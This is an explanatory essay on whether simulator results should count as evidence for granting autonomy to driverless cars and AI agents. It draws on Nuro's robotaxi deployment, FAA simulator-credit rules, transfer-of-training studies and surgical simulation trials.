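# When simulated practice should count as evidence for granting an AI system more autonomy

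## What does it mean to count simulated practice as evidence?

In simulated practice, a person or machine performs a task in an artificial setting built to stand in for the real one. Pilots, surgeons and nurses do part of their training this way, and developers of driverless cars run their software in virtual traffic. Regulators, engineers and critics disagree about whether such practice should also count as evidence in deciding how much autonomy to give a system. Autonomy here means how much the system may do without a human approving, watching or standing ready to take over. The alternative form of evidence is a real-world record, which consists of the logged outcomes of a system doing the actual task, with real consequences.

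On 24 November 2026, the self-driving company Nuro, with the carmaker Lucid and the ride-hailing firm Uber, announced that it had removed the human supervisor from its robotaxis in part of the San Francisco Bay Area. Kothari, in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch*, reports that more than 100 of the cars had driven on public roads there and in Houston since January, always with a person in the driver's seat. According to Faisal (2026), in *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver*, Nuro had also tested the cars empty on a closed course in Las Vegas, where it staged pedestrian encounters and right-of-way violations, and had run large-scale simulations. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had granted the permit in May. The regulator and the company each had to judge whether the evidence justified removing the supervisor.

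Even the supervised miles, which seem the most solid part of that evidence, are a stand-in for driverless miles. A safety driver can take over when the car gets into trouble. GeekRadar's *Uber's Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver's seat empty* (2026) points out that without one, the car has to bring itself to a predictable stop and explain the pause to its passengers. According to Kothari, the cars in the driverless tests also have newer hardware and software than those in the supervised phase, so some of the record comes from an earlier version.

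Nuro is deploying in stages. A stage has a fixed level of autonomy and stated conditions for moving to the next. Employees ride first, and the companies plan to admit the public in early 2027. Each move to a new stage needs its own justification, and simulation can support it in more than one way.

### Training, testing and estimation

People use simulators to train a system, which improves it; to test it, which reveals its faults; and to estimate how often it will fail in use. Arguments about "simulated miles" tend to run these together. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, separates testing from estimation with a comparison to learning to drive. During practice an instructor repeats the difficult manoeuvres to find weaknesses. During the examination an examiner follows a set protocol to decide whether the candidate's present driving is acceptable.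 The activity is much the same, but the results support different conclusions. (Zhao adds that even the examination route need not be representative of everyday driving.)

An invented example with round numbers shows how far apart the uses can drift. Suppose a car meets pedestrian crossings of two types. At 999 of every 1,000 it has a clear view, and there it brakes too late once in 10,000 times. At the other one a parked van hides the pedestrian, and the car brakes too late half the time. To get the overall failure rate, multiply how often each situation occurs by how often the car fails in it, and add up:

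0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0006, or 6 failures per 10,000 crossings.

Engineers now train the car on hidden pedestrians in a simulator until it fails only one time in ten. They then test it on 200 simulated van crossings and collect recordings of about 20 failures, which are useful to study. But this 10% failure rate shouldn't be taken as the car's failure rate on the road. If the simulator is accurate, the formula gives a road rate of about 2 per 10,000, which is 500 times lower.

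Even that estimate depends on two facts from outside the simulator: how often vans really hide pedestrians, and whether the one-in-ten figure holds on real streets. Suppose real pedestrians step out faster than simulated ones and the car fails three times in ten. The true rate is then about 4 per 10,000. Training succeeded, because the rate used to be 6, and testing succeeded as well, but the estimate was still only half the true rate.

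Counting faults misleads for a related reason. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing 100 such faults lowers the failure rate by 100/5,000, or 0.02 failures a year. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much. A simulator that finds many rare faults could therefore produce a long list of faults whose removal barely makes the system safer.

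In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to driverless cars. Developers often test a car on a catalogue of dangerous scenarios instead of accumulating miles. Even after the car has been through the entire catalogue, its remaining risk is unknown, because coverage measures which situations the testers tried, not how often each one occurs. Scenario tests can support a risk estimate only if testers know the real frequencies. They can then oversample the dangerous cases and weight the results back down, so one campaign can both test those cases and estimate the risk.

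The same point applies to the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which an automated system is meant to work. For example, Electrek reports that Nuro's permit covers Santa Clara and San Mateo counties at up to 45 miles per hour, day or night. Such a domain limits where, when and how fast the car may drive, but doesn't specify which conditions it will mostly meet there. In the invented example, moving the car to a district where vans block the view at one crossing in 100 raises the failure rate to about 11 per 10,000, even though the car is the same and the official domain perhaps is too.

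### What goes wrong when the simulator is wrong

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between what happens in a simulation and what happens in the matching real situation. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this gap can make a test misleading. If the simulator is more benign than reality, failures that would occur on the road never appear in the simulation, which creates false confidence. The simulator's own quirks also create false alarms, and engineers spend time on defects that the real car doesn't have.

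How accurate a simulator needs to be depends on its use. A trainer can use a fairly crude one if it improves the real system, which can be checked afterwards. A tester can try to reproduce a suspicious failure on a real vehicle. Estimation requires more accuracy because the estimated failure rate goes straight into the decision about autonomy. If that estimate is too low, people on the road are exposed to the extra risk before anyone discovers the error.

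A robot experiment shows that these uses are distinct in practice. *DreamFAR* (2026), from Amazon FAR and three American universities, presents a neural-network simulator that predicts what a two-armed robot's cameras would see after each movement. The simulator worked well for training. The researchers started with 75 real demonstrations of putting bags of chips into a basket and added 75 that an operator had recorded inside the simulator. The robot's score on the real task nearly doubled, to 63%, though each version had only ten real trials.

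The researchers also tested whether the simulator could replace real evaluation. They ran an early and a late version of a control program on three other tasks, 32 times each in simulation and 32 times on the real robot. Average progress in simulation correlated with average progress on the real robot at 0.71, but this was based on only six data points. The simulator's scores tended to be too high, and it ranked the two versions correctly on two of the three tasks. Someone who had seen only the training result would probably have expected the simulator to predict real performance better than this.

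A simulator that ranks versions of a system correctly may still not give a usable failure rate. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports that simulated and real performance correlated strongly across four tasks, but that scores were slightly higher in the simulator. The paper argues that this bias does little harm, since a version that wins clearly in simulation is likely to win in reality too. That seems right for choosing between two versions, but even a small upward bias could make the winner look safe enough to run unsupervised when it isn't.

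### What "more autonomy" means for software

Greater autonomy is harder to see in an AI agent, a language model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools, than in a car, where the driver's seat is empty. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user. It follows one request through all five, keeping the model and its tools the same. The user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

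| Level | Role of the user | What happens to the request | How the user can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search terms, summaries and code | Full control throughout |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks | Take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for direction and preferences | Pause the agent, comment, request changes |
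| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses sources, data and format, and turns to the user for passwords or sign-off | Approve or reject |
| 5 | Observer | The agent turns the request into a finished report alone | Read the logs; use an emergency off-switch |

Because the model is the same in every row, autonomy in this scheme is something the developer chooses. A very capable agent can sit at level 2, and a modest one can run at level 5 on a narrow job. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from the range of actions open to an agent. Their example is an agent that can only use a calculator but does so all day with nobody watching: high autonomy, very little reach. A good test score therefore doesn't settle which level an agent should have. (The essay goes on to propose autonomy certificates, which a third party would issue to cap an agent's level.)

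The levels also show a problem with promoting an agent on its record. At level 2 the user catches and repairs some of the agent's mistakes, so the finished work is better than the agent would have produced alone, and a log of good outcomes is evidence about the user and agent together. At level 4, users may also stop reading what they approve, a concern raised in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. An agent might then collect hundreds of approvals that show very little about its judgement.

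Several recent proposals turn levels like these into stages, with rules for moving between them. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent has a separate level of autonomy for each skill. To move up, it needs evidence of competence at that skill and a recorded human authorisation. If quality drops, the system moves it down automatically. The proposals differ over what kind of evidence an agent should need to move up.

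### Credit for simulation, or trust only from real operation

One position is that simulated practice should earn credit once someone has shown that the simulator is good enough. Credit means a rule that lets simulated practice replace a stated amount of required real experience, as aviation regulators allow for some of a pilot's hours. The case for this position starts with the limits of road testing. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show a fatality rate comparable to human drivers', that a software change can require new evidence, and that road tests expose other people to the failures the tests are meant to find. A simulator can repeat a rare, dangerous event a thousand times without hurting anyone.

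Among proposals for AI agents, *Soei* (2026) is near this end. A coding agent gets a level of autonomy for a class of tasks when its scores on a prepared set of tests meet the required marks. The agent can still lose that level based on evidence from production use.

The opposing view is that an AI system can earn trust only through real operation. A simulator contains only the hazards its builders thought of or recorded, so its results don't cover the ones they missed. Turning test results into a failure rate also requires real-world data on how often each situation occurs. And when a simulation creates false confidence, the problem is hard to detect using that same simulation. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for agents that repair computer networks, leans toward this view. Its agents gain autonomy after a minimum period of sustained results, measured by incidents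 resolved correctly, time taken, unnecessary or wrong actions, and how often the system had to undo an agent's changes.

No system can meet a strict demand for a real record before its first unsupervised trip, because it has no record of unsupervised operation yet. Whoever approves that trip has to rely on supervised driving, a closed course or a simulation, each of which differs from the real thing in some respect. In the credit position, "good enough" is too vague, because a simulator could reproduce braking distances very well and pedestrians very badly.

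A more plausible, middle position is that the weight of simulated practice depends on the claim, the stage and how much harm an error would do. Lambertenghi and colleagues argue that evidence for a simulator's realism has to be judged against the particular conclusion being drawn. Simulation can support "the new software handles hidden pedestrians better than the old" far more easily than "the car will crash less than once in so many million miles". The stage matters because, with a safety driver in the car, there is some chance of discovering that an estimate was over-optimistic before anyone is harmed. The potential harm matters because a collision can't be undone, whereas a person can throw away a bad draft.

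*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) takes a similar position on AI agents. Evidence for giving an agent more authority may come from simulation, trading with pretend money, restricted real operation, or shadow mode, in which a system makes decisions on live cases without acting on them. Independently governed sources must supply or corroborate the evidence, so that an agent cannot vouch for its own results or authorise its own promotion.

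A developer who takes the middle position has to write down the reasoning, usually as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case for the Gravity would have to show which conclusions rest on simulation and why the simulator is accurate enough for each. The research behind such arguments is still patchy. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving, and only 61 measured more than one of the four things that matter here: what the sensors pick up, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves, and whether the outcome is safe.

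## How much simulator time do aviation regulators credit, and does the skill transfer?

Aviation regulators have given credit for simulator practice for more than fifty years, and have had to specify how much. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides which devices trainee pilots may use, how many hours on each can replace flight hours, and what pilots must still do in a real aircraft. Researchers have separately measured how much flying time the devices save, but their measurements had surprisingly little influence on the numbers in the rules.

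### Device grades and credit limits

The FAA ranks training devices by how closely they reproduce an aircraft. Aviation training devices, which are either basic or advanced, rank lowest. They began as personal computers with a steering yoke, throttle and rudder pedals attached. Flight training devices rank next. The FAA's *Aircraft Flight Simulator Use in Pilot Training, Testing, and Checking* (1996) defines them as replicas of an aircraft's instruments, panels and controls. They don't have to move or show a view out of the window. Full flight simulators rank highest and are full-sized replicas of a specific cockpit on a moving platform. The FAA's *Aviation Training Device Credit for Pilot Certification* (2016) lists flight training devices at Levels 4 to 7 and full flight simulators at Levels A to D, with D the most demanding.

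In 1999, the General Accounting Office (GAO, the audit arm of Congress, now the Government Accountability Office) reported that a desktop training device cost $5,000 to $10,000 and an airline's full simulator cost up to $20 million.

The clearest example of credit depending on a device's grade is the instrument rating, which a pilot needs to fly in cloud or poor visibility. It requires 40 hours of flying by instruments alone. Under the 2016 rule, a pilot can do up to 10 of those hours on a basic device or 20 on an advanced one, and the combined limit for all devices is normally 20. For flight schools with an approved 35-hour course, the limits are 25% of the hours on a basic device, 40% on an advanced one, and 50% on any mixture of devices and simulators.

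Other certificates have tighter limits. *Aeronautical experience* in the eCFR, the continuously updated online text of US federal regulations, lets private pilots count 2.5 simulated hours towards their required 40. They can count 5 if they train at a certificated training centre, whose graduates need only 35 hours in total. Sport pilots, who hold a simpler certificate, can count 2.5 hours towards their 20 under a rule last amended in July 2025, according to the eCFR's *What aeronautical experience must I have*. For the airline transport certificate, which airline captains hold, the regulation reproduced in Angle of Attack's *Aeronautical Experience* allows 100 simulated hours out of 1,500.

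| Requirement | Hours required | Most that simulation can supply | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport pilot, total | 20 | 2.5 | 13% |
| Private pilot, total | 40 (35 at a training centre) | 2.5 (5 at a training centre) | 6% (14%) |
| Instrument rating, instrument time | 40 | 10 on a basic device, 20 on an advanced one | 25% or 50% |
| Airline transport, total | 1,500 | 100 | 7% |
| Airline transport, instrument time | 75 | 25 (50 at a training centre) | 33% (67%) |
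| Airline transport, time in the class of airplane | 50 | 25, in a full flight simulator only | 50% |

Regulators let simulation supply half or more of the hours required for a narrow skill such as instrument flying, but only a small part of a pilot's total required experience. This seems sensible, since total hours partly measure exposure to unplanned events, such as odd weather or confusing instructions from a controller. The airline transport certificate also requires 250 hours in an actual airplane, either as pilot in command or performing those duties under supervision.

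The FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) requires applicants for a multi-engine airline transport certificate to take a course that includes simulator training.

### How airlines moved their training into simulators

The first simulators the FAA approved were fairly crude, and pilots still had to taxi, take off, land and fly some approaches in the aircraft. In 1970 the agency let airlines use simulators more widely, for tests as well as training. From late 1973 a captain could fly part of the regular proficiency check in a simulator with an outside view if the captain also made two landings in a real aircraft of the same type.

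The Advanced Simulation Plan, which took effect in July 1980, went much further. It defined several phases of increasingly capable simulators, the forerunners of today's upper levels, and let airlines with better simulators move more training and checking into them. In the highest phase, airlines could do nearly all of the flight training for a new aircraft type in the simulator. A pilot's first flight in the real aircraft could then be an ordinary scheduled flight, with a supervising captain in the other seat.

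Regulators credited simulator time partly to save money and fuel. The FAA also points to emergencies, such as a fire or a total loss of thrust, that instructors cannot safely stage in the air. For these, the simulator adds practice that pilots would not otherwise get, rather than replacing practice in flight.

The 1996 rule opened most of these uses to independent training centres. In its justification, the FAA judged that skills learned in an approved simulator programme would transfer to the aircraft if the student had "prerequisite experience", a condition that is very important in the rule on testing.

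### Who gets the limited certificate

The rule is section 61.64 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and its current text is in the eCFR's *Use of a flight simulator and flight training device*. The relevant part covers type ratings. A type rating qualifies a pilot to fly one particular model of aircraft, and a pilot needs one to command a jet.

An applicant can take the practical test without flying the aircraft at all. The simulator then has to be Level C or higher, and the applicant must do the entire test in it. For an unrestricted jet rating, the applicant must also have one of the following:

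- an unrestricted type rating in another jet of the same class
- 1,000 hours in two different jets of that class
- an appointment by the US armed forces as pilot in command of such a jet
- 500 hours in the very type the rating is for
- 2,000 hours of flying in total, 500 of them in turbine-powered aircraft of the same class

The conditions for turboprops are nearly the same. Helicopter pilots have four routes. Pilots of powered-lift aircraft, which take off vertically and then fly on their wings, have only one, 500 hours in the type itself.

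An applicant who meets none of the conditions must either complete five tasks in a real aircraft or accept a restricted certificate. The tasks are the preflight inspection, a normal takeoff, a normal instrument approach, a missed approach and a normal landing. The restricted certificate bars the holder from serving as pilot in command of that type. To remove the restriction, the pilot has to fly the type for 25 hours, doing the job of pilot in command while a fully qualified pilot in command watches. The observer confirms each flight in writing, and the pilot takes the record to an examiner or an FAA office.

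The limited certificate goes to a fairly small group of pilots, those who test for a type rating wholly in a simulator, lack the listed experience, and don't do the five tasks in an aircraft. An experienced jet pilot who passes the same test can get an unrestricted rating without having flown the new type.

Both pilots have the same simulator result, but the FAA trusts it more for the one whose real-world record shows they can already handle similar aircraft. A developer of driverless cars could make a comparable argument from the record of an earlier software version. But an update can change the software so much that the earlier record effectively belongs to a different driver, which doesn't happen when a pilot changes aircraft.

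The 25 hours are also a working example of a stage, but Section 61.64 sets no standard that the pilot has to reach during them. To leave the stage, the pilot needs only the hours and the signatures.

### Measuring how much flying a simulator saves

Researchers usually measure skill transfer with the transfer effectiveness ratio, which is the number of hours of real practice saved per hour spent in the simulator. To calculate it, they train one group entirely in the aircraft and another partly in the simulator until both reach the same standard.

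transfer effectiveness ratio = (C − E) / S

C is the time the aircraft-only group needs in the aircraft, E is the time the simulator group needs in the aircraft, and S is the time the simulator group spends in the simulator. (Some researchers count attempts at a manoeuvre instead of hours.) A ratio of 1 means that each simulator hour saves one flight hour. A ratio of zero means that the simulator saves no flight time, and a negative ratio means that it increased the flight time students needed.

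In 1971 Povenmire and Roscoe tested a small trainer, the Link GAT-1, on beginners. According to the GAO's *Research Supports Limited Use of Personal Computer Aviation Training Devices for Pilots* (1999), 11 hours in the trainer saved 11 hours of flying, so the ratio of flying hours saved to trainer hours was 1. If the trainer had saved only 9 hours of flying, the ratio would have been about 0.8.

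*Transfer of Training Effectiveness of Personal Computer-Based Aviation Training Devices* (Taylor, Lintern and colleagues, 1997) describes a later experiment at the University of Illinois that found much less transfer. Private pilots trained for the instrument rating, some of them partly on a desktop device. According to the GAO, students who trained only in the airplane needed 51.3 hours on average, and the others needed 47.4 hours in the airplane after 26.5 hours on the device. Each hour on the device therefore saved (51.3 − 47.4) / 26.5, or about 0.15, hours in the airplane.

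Even with a ratio that low, the device can save money. If an hour on the device costs a twentieth of an hour in the airplane, then 26.5 device hours cost about as much as 1.3 flight hours and save 3.9. This supports using the device in training, but it doesn't support the FAA's credit rule, which lets one hour on a device replace one required hour in the air.

The ratio also measures only how well a simulator trains people. There is less evidence on whether simulator scores predict later performance in the air. *Research Recommendations from the Airplane Simulation Transfer Literature* (Neal, Fussell and Hampton, 2020) describes a 2004 experiment in which 75 instrument pilots took a proficiency check on a desktop device, on a flight training device or in an airplane, and then took a second check in the airplane. The researchers found no significant differences between the groups. But performance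 on the first check did not predict performance on the second, which weakens the case for using a single simulated check as a measure of skill.

### Why further simulator hours save less

The first hours in a simulator usually save the most flight time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student's first 5 simulator hours save 5 flight hours, the next 5 save 2, and the 5 after that save half an hour. The student saves an average of 0.5 flight hours per simulator hour over all 15 hours, but only 0.1 over the last 5. A regulator deciding where to cap the credit needs the figure for the last hours, and a study with a single simulator group can't measure it.

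Povenmire and Roscoe looked for this pattern in a second study in 1973. According to the GAO's summary, an hour in the trainer saved more than an hour of flying at first, but less than an hour as total trainer time approached 11 hours.

The Illinois experiment suggests a reason, although it had only one simulator group and so couldn't trace the curve directly. Taylor and colleagues found savings of 15% to over 40% on some exercises. On others, the simulator group saved nothing or needed up to 25% more airplane time. The device generally helped most when a lesson introduced something new. A plausible explanation, though not a general law, is that a desktop device teaches procedures well, but once students know them, they need to practise the parts of flying that it reproduces badly.

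The researchers thought that students could get the same 3.9-hour saving from fewer device hours if instructors used the device only for the early lessons where it helps most. If they were right, 0.15 understates what a well-planned course would achieve, and the ratio depends on the syllabus as well as the device. A regulator who approves only the device would then be overlooking part of what produces the saving.

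### Where the credit hours came from

The FAA approved desktop devices for 10 hours of instrument credit in May 1997, after receiving two studies, neither of which addressed how many hours to allow. The second study, from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, compared 66 students on two desktop devices and one flight training device and found no significant differences in how quickly the groups reached the standard in the airplane. But it had no airplane-only group, so it couldn't show whether any of the devices helped.

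The agency therefore relied on professional judgement. The GAO found that proposals ranged from zero to 20 hours, that officials regarded 10 as a reasonable compromise, and that manufacturers had told them they needed credit hours to sell their equipment. The older allowance of 20 hours on flight training devices was also based on judgement, and the FAA had never sponsored a study of those devices. When the FAA raised the limits for advanced devices in 2016, it justified the change mainly by what newer devices can simulate, such as icing, turbulence and hundreds of equipment failures.

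The exact number of simulator hours credited matters less in practice than it seems, for two reasons. First, students typically took about 70 hours to become proficient enough for the instrument tests, far more than the minimum of 35 to 40, so a generous allowance rarely sent an unready pilot to the test. Second, instrument students had to pass a flight test with an FAA-designated examiner, whatever they had trained on, though several experts told the GAO that this test is an imperfect backstop because it shows only how a pilot performs on one day.

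A developer who applies aviation's percentages to an AI system would be relying on numbers that depend on these other safeguards. For an airline pilot, 100 simulated hours out of 1,500 are acceptable partly because the pilot flies the other 1,400 in real aircraft.

### A private-pilot course planned at 60% simulation

*Transfer of Training from Flight Training Devices to Flight for Ab-Initio Pilots* (Macchiarella, Arban and Doherty, 2006) describes a trial of simulation for beginners that started at Embry-Riddle in 2005, using a course the FAA had specially approved. Students were to train for 69.7 hours, with 60% of that time in a flight training device and only about 28 hours in the air. The device had a real Cessna cockpit, a 220-degree view and an aerodynamic model built from the university's own flight tests.

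The university randomly assigned students to this course or to one flown entirely in the airplane. Students on the mixed course had to perform each task to the FAA's test standard in the device before trying it in the air. For each of 34 tasks, instructors counted how many attempts each student needed in the airplane to reach the standard.

For normal landings the difference was striking. Students who trained only in the airplane needed 20.8 attempts on average, and those who had used the device needed 5.1. The ratio was 2.1, so each simulated landing saved about two real ones. Results for other tasks varied widely:

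| Task | Attempts in the airplane, airplane-only group | Attempts in the airplane, device group | Transfer effectiveness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic patterns | 11.7 | 4.0 | 2.19 |
| Normal and crosswind landing | 20.8 | 5.1 | 2.10 |
| Engine starting | 4.8 | 1.5 | 0.59 |
| Power-off stall | 5.4 | 2.8 | 0.27 |
| Navigating by landmarks and calculation | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.09 |
| Soft-field takeoff | 2.5 | 2.3 | 0.06 |
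| Diverting to another airport | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.02 |

The ratio was positive for 33 of the 34 tasks, and the difference was statistically significant for 18. Some ratios may be low only because the task takes few attempts to learn in an airplane. The airplane-only group, for example, needed just one or two attempts to learn to divert. But the researchers also link the pattern to the simulator. Its scenery was detailed around the Daytona Beach airport, where students practised landings. Elsewhere it looked right only from about 3,000 feet up, and manoeuvres that pilots fly low over the ground showed no significant benefit. Basic instrument tasks also transferred poorly, perhaps because the simulated air was too smooth.

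The same device was therefore excellent for landings at a particular airport but nearly worthless for cross-country navigation, a difference that a single grade such as "Level 6" does not show.

Macchiarella, Brady and Lyon's *An Application of High Fidelity FTDs for Ab Initio Pilot Training* also reports that the device's share of the training fell from 60% to 45.5% by the end of the course, after instructors added lessons just before the final test. The instructors were responsible for whether their students passed, and they may have seen real weaknesses or simply been cautious. The study doesn't show which. Of the 52 students who enrolled, 27% dropped out, leaving 38 for the analysis, a small sample for judging 34 separate tasks. Even so, 45.5% is a far larger share of training than the 2.5 or 5 hours that the ordinary rules credit, so the caps for private pilots look conservative as a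 judgement about training.

### Wrong habits and missing accident data

Simulators can also teach habits that interfere with flying the real aircraft, which psychologists call negative transfer. One aviation psychologist gave the GAO the example of a pilot who learns with the landing-gear switch on the left and the flap switch on the right, then moves to an aircraft where they are reversed. Critics of desktop devices worried that the instruments were only about three-quarters of actual size and that pilots might fall back on wrongly learned responses in an emergency. Most experts the GAO consulted thought the devices posed no such safety problem.

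The Illinois data don't settle whether simulator training causes negative transfer. The simulator group did worse on some exercises, but the GAO notes that the differences were small enough to be chance, and that the experiment could also have missed small amounts of negative transfer. An average ratio can hide negative transfer too, because savings on ten common tasks will outweigh one dangerous habit that matters only in a rare emergency.

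The crash of American Airlines flight 587 in New York in November 2001, which killed 265 people, shows how serious such a habit might be. The Airbus A300 met another aircraft's wake shortly after takeoff, and the first officer pushed the rudder pedals hard from side to side until the tail fin broke off. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed these unnecessary inputs, and named the sensitive design of the rudder controls and parts of the airline's upset-recovery training as contributing factors. One simulator exercise suppressed the aircraft's response to the controls at first, so it rolled further than a real one would. The Board concluded that this could have given the first officer an exaggerated idea of a wake's effects and of how forcefully to respond, but it could not establish that the exercise caused his reaction. Still, the simulator passed as realistic, the exercise was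 meant to make flying safer, and counting the hours saved would probably not have revealed the fault.

Researchers would have to follow pilots for years to find out whether simulator training makes them safer or less safe. The GAO searched about 700 studies and articles in 1999 and found no empirical evidence on the long-term safety effects of desktop devices, or of the flight training devices that schools had been using for decades. The FAA wasn't collecting the data such a study would need. It had asked for voluntary reports on the use of desktop devices but had received none two years later.

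Evidence is lacking here, but the safety experts the GAO interviewed didn't expect harm. As an inexpensive remedy, the GAO recommended recording on the application form how many hours each pilot had trained on which device, so that researchers could later match training to accidents. FAA officials agreed. Experts thought such data could reveal any large safety risk, though presumably not smaller ones.

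More recent research has still mostly studied short-term skill. Neal and colleagues found 26 experiments on airplane simulators published between 2004 and 2018. Pilots took the final test in a real aircraft in only ten of them, while in the other 16 another simulator stood in for the aircraft.

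## What have surgery and nursing learned from replacing real practice with simulation?

Researchers have followed surgical trainees into the operating room and nursing students into their first jobs after simulator practice. The surgical trials mostly test whether simulator practice helps trainees who also get the usual training. The largest nursing trial tested whether simulation can replace some of the usual clinical training, which is what a regulator needs to know when deciding whether to give credit for simulated practice.

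### A trial that ended in the operating room

Laparoscopic surgeons work through small cuts with long instruments while watching a screen. As the technique spread after 1989, it brought more complications, particularly during a surgeon's first operations, so surgeons had good reason to want practice that didn't involve patients.

*Virtual Reality Training Improves Operating Room Performance* (Seymour, Gallagher and colleagues, 2002) tested simulated practice on 16 surgical residents at Yale in their first four years of specialist training. Eight, chosen at random, trained on a virtual reality simulator in addition to their normal programme, and the other eight followed the normal programme alone. The simulator was crude and showed no organs. Residents used one instrument to hold a sphere inside a virtual cube and an electric hook to touch the sphere.

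Each resident then helped remove a patient's gallbladder alongside an experienced surgeon. Two investigators watched videos of the stage where the resident separates the gallbladder from the liver, and checked each minute of video for eight kinds of error. Neither the surgeon nor the investigators knew which group the resident was in. Residents who had used the simulator made an average of 1.19 errors per operation, compared with 7.38 for the others. Six of the recorded errors were takeovers by the supervising surgeon, all in the group without simulator training.

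The abstract also reports that the simulator group was 29% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant in the full results. Speed could have affected the error count, since a longer operation gives more minutes in which to record errors. But a 29% difference in time would raise the count by a factor of only about 1.4, and the actual difference was sixfold.

A trial with eight people per group can detect an effect that large. Its findings on particular injuries are less certain. One resident in the simulator group injured the gallbladder, compared with five in the other group. The paper reports a p-value below 0.04 from a chi-square test, which is unreliable with so few people. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives about 0.12 for the same counts.

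The trial was also far too small to measure rare, serious harm. Suppose all eight residents in a group each operate once without causing a serious injury. At 95% confidence, the highest injury rate p compatible with this result satisfies (1 − p)⁸ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.31. Eight operations without a serious injury therefore can't rule out a rate of three in ten. Seymour and colleagues also defined errors as departures from good technique and didn't link them to patients' later outcomes.

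The trial added simulator sessions to normal training, so it couldn't measure how much operating experience they could replace, and it gives no equivalent of aviation's transfer effectiveness ratio. It also covered a narrow manual skill. When a surgeon in the audience asked whether virtual reality could teach judgement, such as when to switch to open surgery, Seymour replied that other simulators could but this one wasn't designed to.

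### Mixed results in later trials

Some later trials support the Yale result. *The role of simulation in the development of technical competence*, a literature review, includes a 2004 trial by Grantcharov and colleagues in which 20 surgical trainees operated on real patients before and after the training period. Those who used a simulator became faster, made fewer errors and moved more economically.

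Other studies are less encouraging. Ohtake, Makiyama and colleagues (2021), in *Training on a virtual reality laparoscopic simulator improves performance*, had 12 urology residents remove a pig's kidney, half of them after simulator training. Ratings of efficiency differed significantly between the two groups, but operating time and ratings of autonomy, dexterity, depth perception and tissue handling did not. With only 12 residents, they could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

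*Immersive Extended Reality (I-XR) in Medical and Nursing for Skill Competency*, a 2025 systematic review, includes a larger German trial that tested 100 medical students on gallbladder removal using pig organs. Students who had trained on a simulator and a physical practice box took about a quarter less time than untrained students and made about a fifth fewer movements. But the two groups did not differ significantly on either of two standard ratings of surgical skill.

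The Yale trial found fewer errors but no clear gain in speed, while the German trial found faster work but no clear gain in rated skill. Simulator practice probably helps beginners with basic technique, but what improves seems to depend on the trainees, the task and the measure. A regulator shouldn't take faster work in the real setting as proof of safer work.

### Training to a standard

Seymour and colleagues set a target for residents on the simulator using the results of four experienced surgeons, who each did the task ten times. Residents then trained in sessions of about an hour until they met the target with both hands on two attempts in a row, rather than for a fixed number of hours. Under this approach, called proficiency-based progression, some residents needed three sessions and others eight. A five-session rule would have stopped some before they met the target and kept others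 practising after they had met it.

The requirement for two successes in a row guards against luck. Suppose a resident who isn't yet competent meets the target by chance on one attempt in five. This resident will pass after an average of 5 attempts if one success is enough, but 30 if two in a row are required. Lucky passes are a worse problem when a developer reruns a test until an AI agent passes, because software can make thousands of attempts overnight.

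The value of a fixed standard depends on whose performance it is based on and what task it measures. This one came from four surgeons at one university, and Seymour and colleagues wrote that the wider profession still had to validate it. The task was touching spheres, and matching an expert at that doesn't make a resident as good as the expert at surgery.

Practice hours are easier for a regulator to measure than competence, and some regulators set requirements for both. The UK Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC)'s *Standards for pre-registration nursing programmes* (2018) requires a minimum number of practice hours and a score of 100% on a numeracy test that covers calculating medicines.

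### The skills test for US surgeons

The American Board of Surgery has required US surgeons to pass a test called Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery (FLS) for certification in general surgery since the 2009–2010 academic year. The FLS Program's *Bulletin of Information* (2014) describes a computer-based part on knowledge and a hands-on part on technical skill. ACS and SAGES (2012), two surgeons' societies, say the test is meant to ensure that surgeons of any specialty have the minimum knowledge, judgement and skill for basic laparoscopic operations. US obstetricians and gynaecologists have had to pass this test or an alternative since 2019–2020, according to ABOG's *Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery*.

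The test sets a fairly low bar on purpose. In *A Joint Statement from SAGES and the ABS Advocating FLS Certification*, Seymour, Nepomnayshy and colleagues (2025) write that it prepares residents to take part safely in operations and should not be treated as an assessment of mastery. They recommend that residents pass by the end of their second year, but most don't. In 2023–2024, only 24% of test takers were in their first two years, and 49% were in their fourth or fifth. By then residents have usually been taking part in laparoscopic operations for years, so for many the test comes too late to screen them before their first patient.

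The joint statement also asserts that competence gained in this simulated setting "translates directly to improved clinical performance". It cites a 2010 randomised trial by Sroka and colleagues, which found that training to proficiency on the programme's simulator improved performance in the operating room. This result supports the training, but doesn't establish that the test score predicts how well a surgeon will operate.

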